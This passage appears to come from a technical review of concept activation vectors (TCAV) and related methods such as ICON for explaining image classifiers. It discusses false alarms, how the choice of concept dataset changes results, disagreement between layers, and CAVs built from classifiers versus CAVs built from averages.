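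The fall in accuracy when the dog was removed from the bamboo forest pictures showed how much it mattered to each network. Accuracy fell from 97% to 78% in the first network, but only from 95% to 93% in the last. TCAV scores for "dog" followed these changes more closely than any of the heat map methods in the comparison did.

The likely reason is the choice of concept images. The CAV was trained on 100 pictures with dogs and 100 without, both drawn from sets covering all ten scenes. Dogs in these pictures were no more common in bamboo forests than in bedrooms, so the CAV was unlikely to point towards bamboo. The caption experiment in the original TCAV paper had a similar advantage, since its caption pictures were otherwise blank.

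Yang and Kim compared networks with each other, so their result shows that TCAV can rank networks by how much they depend on a concept. It does not show that TCAV gives a concept with no effect a score near 0.5, which it failed to do in the coloured-bar test.

### Hospital tags and a microscope lens

Another way to create a known answer is to plant an artefact in the training images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of one class. They then added the artefact to new images and counted how many the network reclassified as that class. They considered a network reliant on the artefact if it reclassified more than 85% of the images, and normal if it reclassified fewer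 than 10% for every artefact and class.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers already knew what to look for, but it was less effective for the blur. In a study with 200 participants, concept scores were the only explanations that helped people recognise an unreliable network, and only if the artefact was visible and they had been warned about it. This result is useful to someone who already suspects a specific artefact, but it is weaker evidence about false alarms, because testing for those requires a network that does not use the artefact.

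Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested for false alarms directly. They retrained an ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16 on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, after removing all 795 images that showed the edge of a microscope lens, so the network never saw this artefact in the skin images. For the audit, they inserted an artificial lens into 10% to 90% of the melanoma test images and no others, so the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94.

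They compared four scores. The first was the accuracy of a linear probe, which measures whether the model encodes a concept, not whether it uses it. Two were versions of TCAV, one with a CAV from a classifier and the other with a CAV from the difference between averages. The fourth was their own method, ICON. They rescaled each method's scores for nine artefacts and nine diagnoses to add up to 100%, so an even split would give each 5.6%.

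A second test used a network that had learned to associate the lens with melanoma. Timestamps, which no network had seen in training, were added to some of the pictures with a lens. The correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95. The table gives the results for the last two layers.

| Method | Lens, in a network that never saw it | Timestamp, in a network that uses the lens |
|---|---|---|
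| Linear probe | rises with the correlation, up to 12% | rises with the correlation |
| TCAV with a classifier CAV | stays high, with no steady trend | between 0.5% and 11% |
| TCAV with averages | stays high, with no steady trend | about 9% |
| ICON | below 1% | below 1% |

Rane and colleagues count every score well above zero as a false alarm. This is clearly right for the probe if the score is supposed to measure the network's use of a concept. The probe's score rose although the network had not changed, so the rise must have come from the test images.

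The case is less clear for TCAV. A network trained without images of lenses can't have learned to use a lens as a shortcut, but a lens might still change its output, for example by hiding part of the skin or by resembling something the network has learned to recognise. Comparing the melanoma logit with and without the lens would have shown whether it did.

The rescaling also puts TCAV at a disadvantage. Rane and colleagues measure how far a score is from 0.5, so 0 and 1 both count as the maximum. At a last layer where every run gives 0 or 1, the result can be low only if it averages runs that disagree. The swings from 0.5% to 11% between similar sets of test images are still a bad sign, since the network did not change.

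A method that always gave a low score would pass both tests, so Rane and colleagues also checked that ICON could find a real shortcut. They trained nine more networks with the lens in 10% to 90% of the melanoma images. At the output, ICON's score for the lens rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the network trained with the most lenses. The accuracy that depended on the lens rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points across the nine networks.

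### How ICON divides a layer's variance

ICON looks at all the concepts together. It asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, once the other concepts and the class label have had their share. The calculation has three steps:

1. A standard technique, partial least squares, finds a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. The labels include every concept and the class.
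2. The program subtracts this shared pattern from both sides and looks for the next one. It stops when a new pattern would add less than 1% of the total.
3. Within each pattern, the label with the largest weight gets credit for all the variance it can explain. The next label gets credit only for what it adds, and so on.

The shares for a layer add up to one:

$$\sum_k \text{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

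$\text{Imp}(c_k)$ is the share credited to label $k$, and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of the labels explains.

The coloured bars show why the order in which ICON credits concepts matters. Suppose a layer encodes only orientation, and 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars are red. Colour and orientation then have a correlation of 0.8, so colour alone would explain 0.8² = 64% of the variance, while orientation explains all of it. ICON credits orientation first, which leaves no variance for colour to explain.

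Assigning shared variance to the strongest label is a convention, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, because the data cannot show which of two correlated concepts is responsible for it. It reduces false alarms but could hide a concept that matters. Suppose a network recognises school buses partly by their colour. The label "school bus" may match the activations better than "yellow" does, and would then be assigned all the variance the two share. "Yellow" would be assigned only the additional variance it explains, for example in pictures of lemons and taxis, even though repainting a bus might change the network's answer.

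In the skin networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more at every hidden layer and 42% to 55% at the output of the two networks that Rane and colleagues compared in detail. The percentages in the table above leave this share out, so a score of 10% at a hidden layer could mean 2% or less of the layer's variance.

### One hundred concepts

Rane and colleagues also ran a simulation with 90 small networks and computer-drawn images of coloured shapes. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though many were correlated with a concept that mattered. By default, each method received 30 of the concepts and 500 images.

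Error runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). In the two hidden layers, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and at most 1.2 with ICON. With all 100 concepts, ICON's error in the last hidden layer was still about 0.20, compared with 0.40 to 0.85 for the other methods.

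The comparison with probes and TCAV is not entirely fair, because Rane and colleagues defined true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which is what ICON estimates. TCAV estimates a different quantity, and they note that part of its error comes from the difference in scale.

A concept can also account for much of a layer's variance and still have little effect on the output. In the simulation, concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the task held between 72% and 84% of the true importance in the earlier hidden layer, but 1% or 2% at the output. Even perfect ICON scores for the earlier layer would therefore assign most of the importance to concepts that had almost none at the output. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers for this reason.

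At the output, the share of variance still depends on how common the concept is. Suppose an artefact raises a logit by 2 when present and is independent of everything else. If it appears in a fraction $p$ of the images, it adds a variance of $p(1-p) \times 2^2$. This is 1 if half the images have the artefact but about 0.04 if 1% do, although the effect on each image with the artefact is the same. Like the Sobol index in CRAFT, a share of variance also has no sign.

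Rane and colleagues call ICON observational and advise users to check its findings with other tests. They ran such a check on a network trained to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. ICON had indicated that the network was mainly responding to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

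### From bars to a thousand classes

None of these experiments tested an ordinary ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes. The network tested on the coloured bars had three layers and two classes. Yang and Kim, like Rane and colleagues, started with ImageNet weights, but retraining on ten scene classes or nine diagnoses may have changed what their networks respond to.

Larger networks may also behave differently. Goyal and colleagues found that a ResNet-100 depended more on colour than a small convolutional network did on digits whose colours were partly predictable. If large ImageNet classifiers also tend to use whatever is correlated with a class, a high TCAV score for a correlated concept will more often be correct, though partly by luck. The false alarm for the bars could occur only because the network did not use a feature that was useful for classification, and nobody knows how often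 ImageNet classifiers leave such features unused.

Most of these studies also introduce a method and find that it beats the alternatives. Goyal and colleagues favour their generator, Pahde and colleagues their averages, and Rane and colleagues ICON. The researchers chose their own tests, and a test that suits one method can be unfair to another. Some of the criticism is more credible, however, because it comes from people who proposed the method being criticised. Pahde and Dreyer also co-wrote the ICON paper, which reports false alarms for the CAVs that they themselves had proposed.

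The error in the bar example can occur in a network of any size. It requires only that the concept images differ from the comparison images in a second way that affects the logit. In ImageNet studies, the concept images usually come from a separate collection, so the correlations in that collection matter more than those in ImageNet. The error is unlikely with the artificial red pictures used for the fire engine result, but quite possible with Broden's striped textures.

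## One classifier, two concept datasets

Broden's striped textures are only one possible set of "striped" pictures, and another set might give a different result. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of pictures matters by explaining the same network twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden. The network was a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 365 scene categories of Places365.

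### Hockey arenas and corn fields

For the simplest comparison, Ramaswamy and colleagues used a logistic regression instead of CAVs. It predicts the network's answer from the labels of the objects in each image, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small. The weights show which objects tend to accompany a prediction, but the regression does not use the network's activations. The table lists the concepts with the largest weights for four of the ten randomly chosen scenes.

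| Predicted scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

Part of the difference comes from how common the concepts are in each dataset. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's, so a link between dogs and corn fields is much easier to find in Pascal. The same scene can also look different in the two datasets. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

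Both explanations of "corn field" may correctly describe the photographs they came from. In Pascal, the network may predict "corn field" more often when the picture contains a dog, but that would not show that it uses dogs to recognise corn fields.

### Pool tables that turned into horses

The second comparison used NetDissect, which labels each neuron (a single entry in a layer's activations) with the concept whose outlined regions best match the places where the neuron is strongly active. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets (the paper's appendix counts 69). For example, neuron 239 was labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant".

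A neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues think this rarely explains a neuron's two labels, because only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the usual threshold of 0.04 for both. But this check can miss a neuron that responds to both concepts when one of them is rare. The score is the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. If a neuron is active on 1,000 patches and horses cover only 20 of them, its score for "horse" is at most 0.02, even if every horse activates it.

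Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how much such labels could vary through chance in which images a dataset contains. Their results also apply to CAVs. One measure they consider is recall, the share of images with a concept on which the neuron is active. With $n$ such images, the estimate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

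of the true value with a probability of at least 95%. For dogs, this margin is about 0.14 with ADE20K's roughly 100 dog images and 0.04 with Pascal's 1,200. However, the formula assumes that all the images come from one distribution. Adding more of Pascal's dogs would shrink the margin without making Pascal any more like ADE20K.

### Two CAVs for one sofa

For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 fairly common concepts at the last layer before the logits. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher value to a random image with the concept than to one without it. The average AUC was 0.92 in ADE20K and 0.88 in Pascal, so each CAV separated its own dataset's images well. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. (The main text gives 0.078, but the full list of concepts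 in the appendix averages 0.087.)

| Concept | AUC in ADE20K | AUC in Pascal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.267 |
| Person | 0.922 | 0.921 | 0.253 |
| Chair | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 0.959 | 0.912 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 0.926 | 0.828 | −0.024 |

The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The CAVs were therefore only slightly more alike than two random directions.

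Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report how similar two CAVs from separate halves of ADE20K would be, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from changing the dataset. The similarity might have been fairly low even without that change, as it was for support vector machine CAVs when Schmalwasser and colleagues changed only the random pictures.

High accuracy does not determine the direction, for two reasons. First, many directions can separate a small set of pictures in a large layer, and training picks one of them. This matters less for the scene network, because ADE20K provided about 11,800 training images for only 512 activations.

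The other reason is that a concept has different companions in different datasets. Suppose a dog raises a layer's first activation by 1, a lawn raises the second by 3 and a sofa raises the third by 3. In one dataset every dog is on a lawn, in the other every dog is on a sofa, and the comparison images show none of these things. CAVs computed from averages are then (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Each separates its own images perfectly, but their cosine similarity is

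$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 0 + 0 \cdot 3}{\sqrt{10} \cdot \sqrt{10}} = 0.1$$

Testing a CAV on new pictures from the same dataset would not reveal the problem, because the dogs in those pictures appear alongside the same things. Using more random comparison images would not reveal it either, although Wenkmann and Garreau show that this makes the CAV less variable.

Very different CAVs can give the same TCAV score. If the gradient of a logit is (1, 1), the CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles but both give a sensitivity of 1. Comparing CAV directions is therefore not enough to tell whether two datasets give similar scores. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) compared the importance of concepts instead. They also explained a Places365 ResNet-18 with ADE20K and Pascal, using 730 concepts and 50 scenes. They ranked the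 concepts by importance and divided each rank by the number of concepts to scale the ranks from 0 to 1. A concept's TCAV rank changed by 0.41 on average when the dataset changed.

The shift is large but hard to interpret. Piratla and colleagues also used the last layer before the logits, where a single CAV scores exactly 0 or 1, so many of the 730 concepts probably tied, and ties were ordered alphabetically. A regression on human labels also shifted by 0.41, so replacing CAVs with accurate labels would not solve the problem.

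### Finding horses without having seen one

*Probing the Probes* shows how much the things that often appear with an object can contribute to a concept classifier's accuracy in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each of 148 kinds of object in Broden, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly. They then trained a second classifier for each object, using only images without it. For "horse", the second classifier learned to tell 50 images that the first had mistaken for horses from other images without horses. On average, the second classifiers recognised the original object in new images with 74% accuracy, although their training images never showed it. The first classifiers reached 81%.

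Some of the misclassified images may show cows, which would make the errors slightly less alarming, since a CAV for large grazing animals would partly capture the concept of a horse. But accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images. The artificial edges around the objects may explain some of this drop, but probably not most of it. In some cases the "building" CAV responded to the upper corners of images, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene.

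In the same study, several ways of computing a "dog" CAV gave strongly correlated TCAV scores across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This suggests that the choice of method matters little, but because all the methods used the same pictures, it doesn't show whether the choice of pictures matters.

### Bathrooms are easier to recognise than toilets

A concept explanation can be read as a sequence in which the network first detects a toilet and then concludes that the room is a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether concepts are easy enough to detect for this reading to be plausible. They recorded the activations of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 and trained a linear classifier on them for each Broden concept. Their measure, normalized average precision, is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, and it adjusts for how common the concept is.

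The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scenes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than each of the five main concepts one method used to explain it, which ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Activations from a network trained on Places365 gave similar results.

The comparison favours the scenes because the scene network learned its activations to recognise scenes, while the concept classifiers could only reweight those activations, in some cases using little more than ten positive images. The adjustment also treats every concept as if it appeared in one image out of 365, so a concept can have a high AUC and still count as hard to learn. If a classifier flagged 90% of the images with a concept and 5% of those without it, only about 5% of the images it flagged would contain the concept at that rate.

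Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. That goes too far, because a network can combine several weak cues. If five independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time, so a scene can be easier to recognise than any object in it. Their result is evidence against the idea that the network identifies each object before the scene. TCAV does not depend on that idea, because a TCAV score does not show the order in which the network detects things.

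The result does raise a different problem for TCAV. If bathrooms are easier to detect than toilets, a classifier trained to find toilets may learn to find bathrooms instead. The "toilet" CAV would then point towards the class being tested, which is the same error as in the coloured-bar example.

Long lists of concepts are also hard for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, they recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when they had 8 to check, but 57% when they had 32. Only 6% of participants preferred explanations with 64 concepts to shorter ones.

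### Striped cloth and anemones

Anyone explaining an ImageNet classifier has to make the same choice of pictures, usually from fewer options. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) takes most of its concept images for a ResNet-50 from Broden, including textures such as "striped" and "meshed". Its "anemone" images come from ImageNet's photographs of anemone fish. These match the training data in style, but they presumably show a fish as well as an anemone. A CAV trained on them could point partly towards the fish, which would make a high "anemone" score for the anemone fish class nearly meaningless.

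"Striped" has a similar problem. One user might take close-ups of cloth from Broden, while another searches the web and finds tigers, shirts and awnings. Both would call their concept "striped", and both CAVs could be accurate on their own pictures. If these CAVs differed as much as the two "sofa" CAVs, a reader would need to see the pictures to know what the score measured. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared datasets only for a scene classifier, so the effect for zebras and stripes could be smaller or larger.

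The comparison images are also part of the concept's definition. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for features of skin lesions, using either random lesion images or images without the feature as comparisons. When they used images without the feature, CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often the most similar to each other. They suspect this happened because the two CAVs shared comparison images, and conclude that the CAVs do not represent their labels. A simpler reading is that both CAVs point from skin without visible vessels towards skin with them. They would then be reasonable CAVs for "blood vessels" but poor at distinguishing regular vessels from irregular ones.

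### Should concept images resemble the training data?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept datasets that resemble the network's training data, and they offer a way to check the resemblance. The user resets the network's final step and retrains it on the concept dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. The retrained scene network matched the original on 75.7% of images with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal, which suggests that ADE20K is closer to Places365. ADE20K also has nearly twice as many images, which may account for some of the gap. The check needs no concept labels, so a user could run it on an ImageNet network and Broden before computing any CAVs.

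The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because few large datasets have concept labels. Following it also means giving up one of TCAV's attractions, which Schmalwasser and colleagues describe as the freedom to define a concept independently of the training task and data. A user limited to concept images from ImageNet could not easily test a concept that is rare there.

Concept images that resemble the training data can even make the explanation worse, because they can share its misleading associations. In the coloured-bar example, the false alarm arose when the concept images had the same imbalance as the training images. If the "yellow" pictures came from ImageNet, many might show school buses, and the CAV would point partly towards buses. Ideally, concept images would match the training data in style, such as the distance and lighting of objects, but show yellow and other colours on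 the same kinds of objects. That would require pictures of blue school buses, which ImageNet lacks.

Concepts can also be described in words. Piratla and colleagues do this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and their method also estimates how uncertain each concept is. It gave an average shift in rank between ADE20K and Pascal of 0.19 instead of 0.41. They also applied it to an ImageNet ResNet-18, using 40 classes with a known incidental feature, such as doors in pictures of doormats. For 36 of the classes, the method ranked that feature among the 50 most important of 2,020 candidate concepts.

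The user no longer has to collect concept images, but the result now depends on what CLIP has learned about each word. The method still needs a set of photographs to estimate importance, and it assigns near-zero importance to concepts that rarely or never appear in them. This makes the rankings more stable, but a concept that matters to the network can look unimportant because the photographs rarely show it.

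## Stripes in tigers and leopards: layers and overlapping concepts

Even when the pictures stay the same, a concept has a different CAV at each layer, and scores from different layers can disagree. Nicolson and colleagues trained "striped" CAVs at several layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50, and the classifiers behind the CAVs were more than 96% accurate at every layer tested. But the TCAV scores indicated that stripes favour "tiger" and "leopard" only at layer4.1, one of the last layers. Neither class appeared to be sensitive to stripes at earlier layers, so a user who tested a single layer could have reported either result.

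The leopard result is odd, since leopards have spots. The "striped" CAV at this layer may point partly towards bold, repeated patterns in general, or partly towards big cats, which would raise both logits. Scores for "striped" in a plain-coated cat, such as the cougar, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why layers can disagree

TCAV tests a different change at each layer. Let layer 1 be any early layer and layer 2 any later one, with CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the same concept. A small push along $v_1$ also changes the activations at layer 2. If the matrix $J(x)$ holds the rates at which layer 2's activations respond to layer 1's for image $x$, the chain rule gives

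$$\nabla h_{1,k} \cdot v_1 = \nabla h_{2,k} \cdot \big(J(x)\, v_1\big)$$

The early test therefore amounts to moving the later layer's activations along $J(x)\,v_1$, a direction that can differ between photographs. The later test moves them along $v_2$ for every photograph. The two scores need not agree unless these directions match.

Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs in two layers consistent if, for every input, adding the first CAV, $v_1$, to the earlier layer's activations and running the network forward gives the same activations in the later layer as adding the second CAV there directly. They prove that this is possible only if the part of the network between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at intervals of $v_1$.

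The ReLU, a standard step that replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why this rarely holds. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at zero. No single amount added after the ReLU can match both cases.

Exact consistency is a very strict standard, so the size of the mismatch is more useful to know. Near the end of the ResNet-50, the "striped" CAVs from two layers matched each other better than CAVs trained on random pictures did, but less well than the best direction an optimiser could find. Even that direction left some error, so a better method of computing CAVs could reduce the mismatch but probably not remove it.

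The two layers may also encode different aspects of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues generated DeepDream images from their CAVs. The "car" images from earlier layers showed box-like shapes, while those from later layers showed recognisable sections of cars. Similarly, an early "striped" CAV might represent parallel edges, which tigers share with fences and jumpers, and a later one might represent something closer to striped fur, in which case both scores for "tiger" could be correct.

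The late score may also exaggerate a weak effect, as the rising scores for race in GoogLeNet may have done.

### Counting the disagreements

To find out how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues defined a layer consistency score. If $m$ of $L$ layers have a TCAV score above the average for random CAVs, it is

$$\left|\,2\left(\frac{m}{L} - 0.5\right)\right|$$

The result is 1 if all the layers point the same way and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of seven to one gives 0.75 and a split of six to two gives 0.5.

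The tests covered six ImageNet classes (zebra, leopard, tiger, car wheel, acoustic guitar and academic gown) and 16 concepts, including "striped", "meshed", "snow" and "person". The mean agreement score between layers was 0.868 over the 96 combinations. The layers were evenly split for two combinations, and 14% of combinations scored 0.5 or less. If each of eight layers pointed up or down at random, the mean would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more often than they would by chance.

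The eight results are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All eight layers come from the later part of the network, and most of ResNet-50's blocks add their result to their own input, so neighbouring layers have similar activations.

The score also counts only statistically significant results. If the early-layer "striped" scores for "tiger" were not significant, they would be left out, and the combination could score a perfect 1. The measure is therefore good at finding layers that point in opposite directions, but it can miss a concept that appears to matter at only one layer.

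### Red triangles

A second problem is entanglement, where a CAV labelled with one concept also points towards another. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn images, to study entanglement where the correct answer is known. Each image in the simple version contains four objects, each with one of three colours, one of four shapes and one of three textures. Each class combines two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles", and an image belongs to every class that at least one of its objects fits.

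They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every combination is equally likely | no positive association |
| 2 | only triangles can be red, but triangles can have any colour | small and positive |
| 3 | all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles | almost as high as between two CAVs for the same concept |

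In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high for the class "striped triangles" across several layers, as they should. In the second, "red" scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues argue that this score is misleading because the network does not use red. Their evidence is that the network missed none of the striped triangles, which appeared in 2,374 of the 5,000 test images.

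This shows that the network can detect the class without red, assuming that many of those triangles were blue or green, but red could still have an effect. Suppose a striped triangle adds 6 to the logit, red adds another 2, and the network detects the class whenever the total exceeds 5. It would detect every striped triangle, whatever the colour, and red would still raise the logit. Red is also a perfectly reliable sign of a triangle in this version, so using it as a shortcut would never cause an error on the test images.

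The false alarm is still plausible because of how the concept images were made. Each "red" concept image contains four red objects in shapes from the dataset, and in the second version the only shape is the triangle. The "red" CAV was therefore trained on pictures of triangles, which is the same kind of confounding as in the coloured-bar example. The "red" and "triangle" CAVs were only slightly similar, but a slight overlap was enough for a score of 1.0 in the coloured-bar example.

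Two further tests would resolve the question. Recolouring a striped triangle from red to blue would show whether the logit depends on red. Training the "red" CAV on red squares and circles would show whether the concept images caused the high score, although the network's training data contained no such objects. Both tests would be quick, since Elements takes about four milliseconds to generate an image.

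Elements also shows a conflict between layers that is probably an error. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The positive result is hard to justify because adding crosses to an image does not add a solid red square, yet the CAVs at both layers were more than 93% accurate.

### Red also means "not green"

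Overlap can also be negative. In Elements, CAVs for different colours tended to point away from each other, so the "red" CAV also represented "not green" and "not blue". Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign the network has learned that an object can have only one colour.

The choice of comparison images could produce the same pattern. Suppose a layer encodes $k$ equally common colours in $k$ directions at right angles to one another, with no built-in opposition between them. The comparison images contain all the colours, so a CAV computed from averages points from the mixture towards one colour. The cosine similarity between two such CAVs is

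$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

The formula gives −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. This fits the weaker opposition observed in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours. Nicolson and colleagues used classifiers instead of averages, so the formula is only a rough guide to their results.

The patterns in the ImageNet network were less clear but mostly sensible. The CAVs most similar to "field" were "grass" and "earth", and those most similar to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the pictures used for "hedge" showed a hedge beside a path or road, so a high "hedge" score for a class could reflect sidewalks.

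### Stripes on the left

A CAV can also represent a concept in a particular place. At a convolutional layer, the activations form a grid, and the CAV has a block of numbers $v_{ij}$ for each position in it. The concept sensitivity is the sum of the contributions from all positions:

$$S = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij} \cdot v_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to position $(i,j)$. The spatial norm of the CAV at that position is the length of its block, $\lVert v_{ij} \rVert$. Displayed as a heat map, the spatial norms show where the CAV is concentrated. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity.

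Nicolson and colleagues made Elements images with red objects only on the left, and the resulting CAVs had high norms on the left. For ImageNet, they greyed out either the middle or the edges of striped pictures, and the norms were again high where the stripes remained. When stripes could appear anywhere, the norms averaged over many CAVs were even across the image. Each CAV was still uneven in a way that depended on its random pictures, so a user who computes only one or two may get a CAV that favors one corner by chance.

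This property can be useful. Suppose a layer has one "stripes" activation on the left and one on the right, and the logit for "striped triangles on the left" has the gradient (1, 0). An ordinary "striped" CAV of (1, 1) gives a sensitivity of 1, as does a left-hand CAV of (1, 0), but a right-hand CAV of (0, 1) gives 0. The ordinary score shows only that stripes matter, while the difference between the left-hand and right-hand scores shows that their location matters too.

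Nicolson and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a network on classes that depend on location. For the class "striped triangles on the left", left-hand stripes and triangles scored high, while the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from random CAVs. In the ImageNet network, some concepts scored above or below neutral for "anemone fish" depending on whether they were in the middle of the picture or at the edges. The same approach could help to separate a zebra's stripes from stripes on a fence behind it.

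Spatial norms describe only the CAV. A class may not depend on a location with a high norm, because the gradient there may be close to zero. Spatial norms are also unavailable for vision transformers. In a preliminary test with a ViT-B/16, left-hand and right-hand CAVs still gave different scores, but the differences were smaller than in a ResNet-50.

### Classifier weights or averages

The CAVs in these experiments came from linear classifiers. Pahde and colleagues compare this method with taking the difference between average activations, and describe the two as opposite prediction problems. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, so it can use anything that helps separate the pictures. Predicting the activations from the label gives the difference between averages, which is closer to a measure of what changes when the concept is present.

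Pahde and colleagues also work out how far the noise cancelling described earlier can turn a classifier's CAV. In their example, the concept raises only the first of two activations. Shared noise moves both activations along a line at an angle $\tau$ to the second axis, and each also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For every unit of weight on the first activation, the best separation puts this weight on the second:

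$$w_2 = -\frac{\sin\tau \cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

With $\tau = 45°$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the weight is −0.83, and the CAV is about 40 degrees away from the concept's true direction. More pictures would not correct the tilt, because the tilted direction separates them better than the true one.

The scale of the activations also matters. Suppose a concept's true direction is (1, 1) and a logistic regression finds it correctly. If the first activation were ten times as large, the true direction would be (10, 1), but the regression's weights would become (0.1, 1), about 79 degrees away, because a larger activation needs a smaller weight. The difference between averages doesn't have this problem because it scales with the activations.

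Pahde and colleagues also tested the two methods on real networks, using matched images with and without a concept. The change in activations between the matched images gives the concept's true direction for that image. In a VGG16, CAVs computed from averages were closer to this direction than those from a support vector machine at all 13 convolutional layers and in all three datasets, although the support vector machine was better at separating the images. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which CAV has the better direction. On the artificial birds, most classifier CAVs were more than 90% accurate on new images, including in networks where they gave TCAV scores that were too low.

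Sensitivity maps of the birds suggest how those scores went wrong. When the CAV was computed from averages, the positive sensitivity was concentrated on the part that defined the class. For some wings in VGG16, the classifier CAV produced so much negative sensitivity outside the wing that the total was negative, even though the network had to use the wing to identify the class.

Pahde and colleagues ran a practical test of CAVs by using them to remove a shortcut from networks. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, trained networks on the collection, and then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp CAV. If the CAV has the right direction, the retrained network should rely less on timestamps. The table shows accuracy when every test image has a timestamp.

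| Network | No correction | Support vector machine | Best of four classifiers | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 36% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 61% | 72% | 73% |

CAVs based on averages did best in all four networks, but their lead over the best classifier-based CAV was large only in VGG16. For real sticking plasters in the same kind of photographs, the choice of CAV made little difference to accuracy. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained on skin images, so the size of the advantage may differ in an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

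Averages have the weakness seen with the coloured bars, where the CAV also picked up a second concept that was more common in one group of pictures. Suppose a second concept $B$ appears in a fraction $p_1$ of the concept images and $p_0$ of the comparison images. If the effects of the two concepts on the activations simply add up, the CAV is

$$d_C + (p_1 - p_0)\, d_B$$

where $d_C$ and $d_B$ are the true directions of the two concepts. If 60% of the striped pictures and 5% of the random ones show cloth, the "striped" CAV contains 0.55 times the cloth direction. A classifier can sometimes avoid this error.

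Delzer and Bender generally prefer averages because of the noise problem, provided that all the pictures come from one class. In their own experiments on removing shortcuts, however, they treated the choice of method as a setting to tune and picked whichever gave the best accuracy on validation images. For most of their datasets, the smallest groups had only two validation images each, so the choice was not very reliable. Someone computing a TCAV score has no such accuracy figure to tune against. Computing both kinds of CAV is a reasonable precaution, and a large difference between their scores is a reason to distrust at least one of them.

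### Checks and their limits

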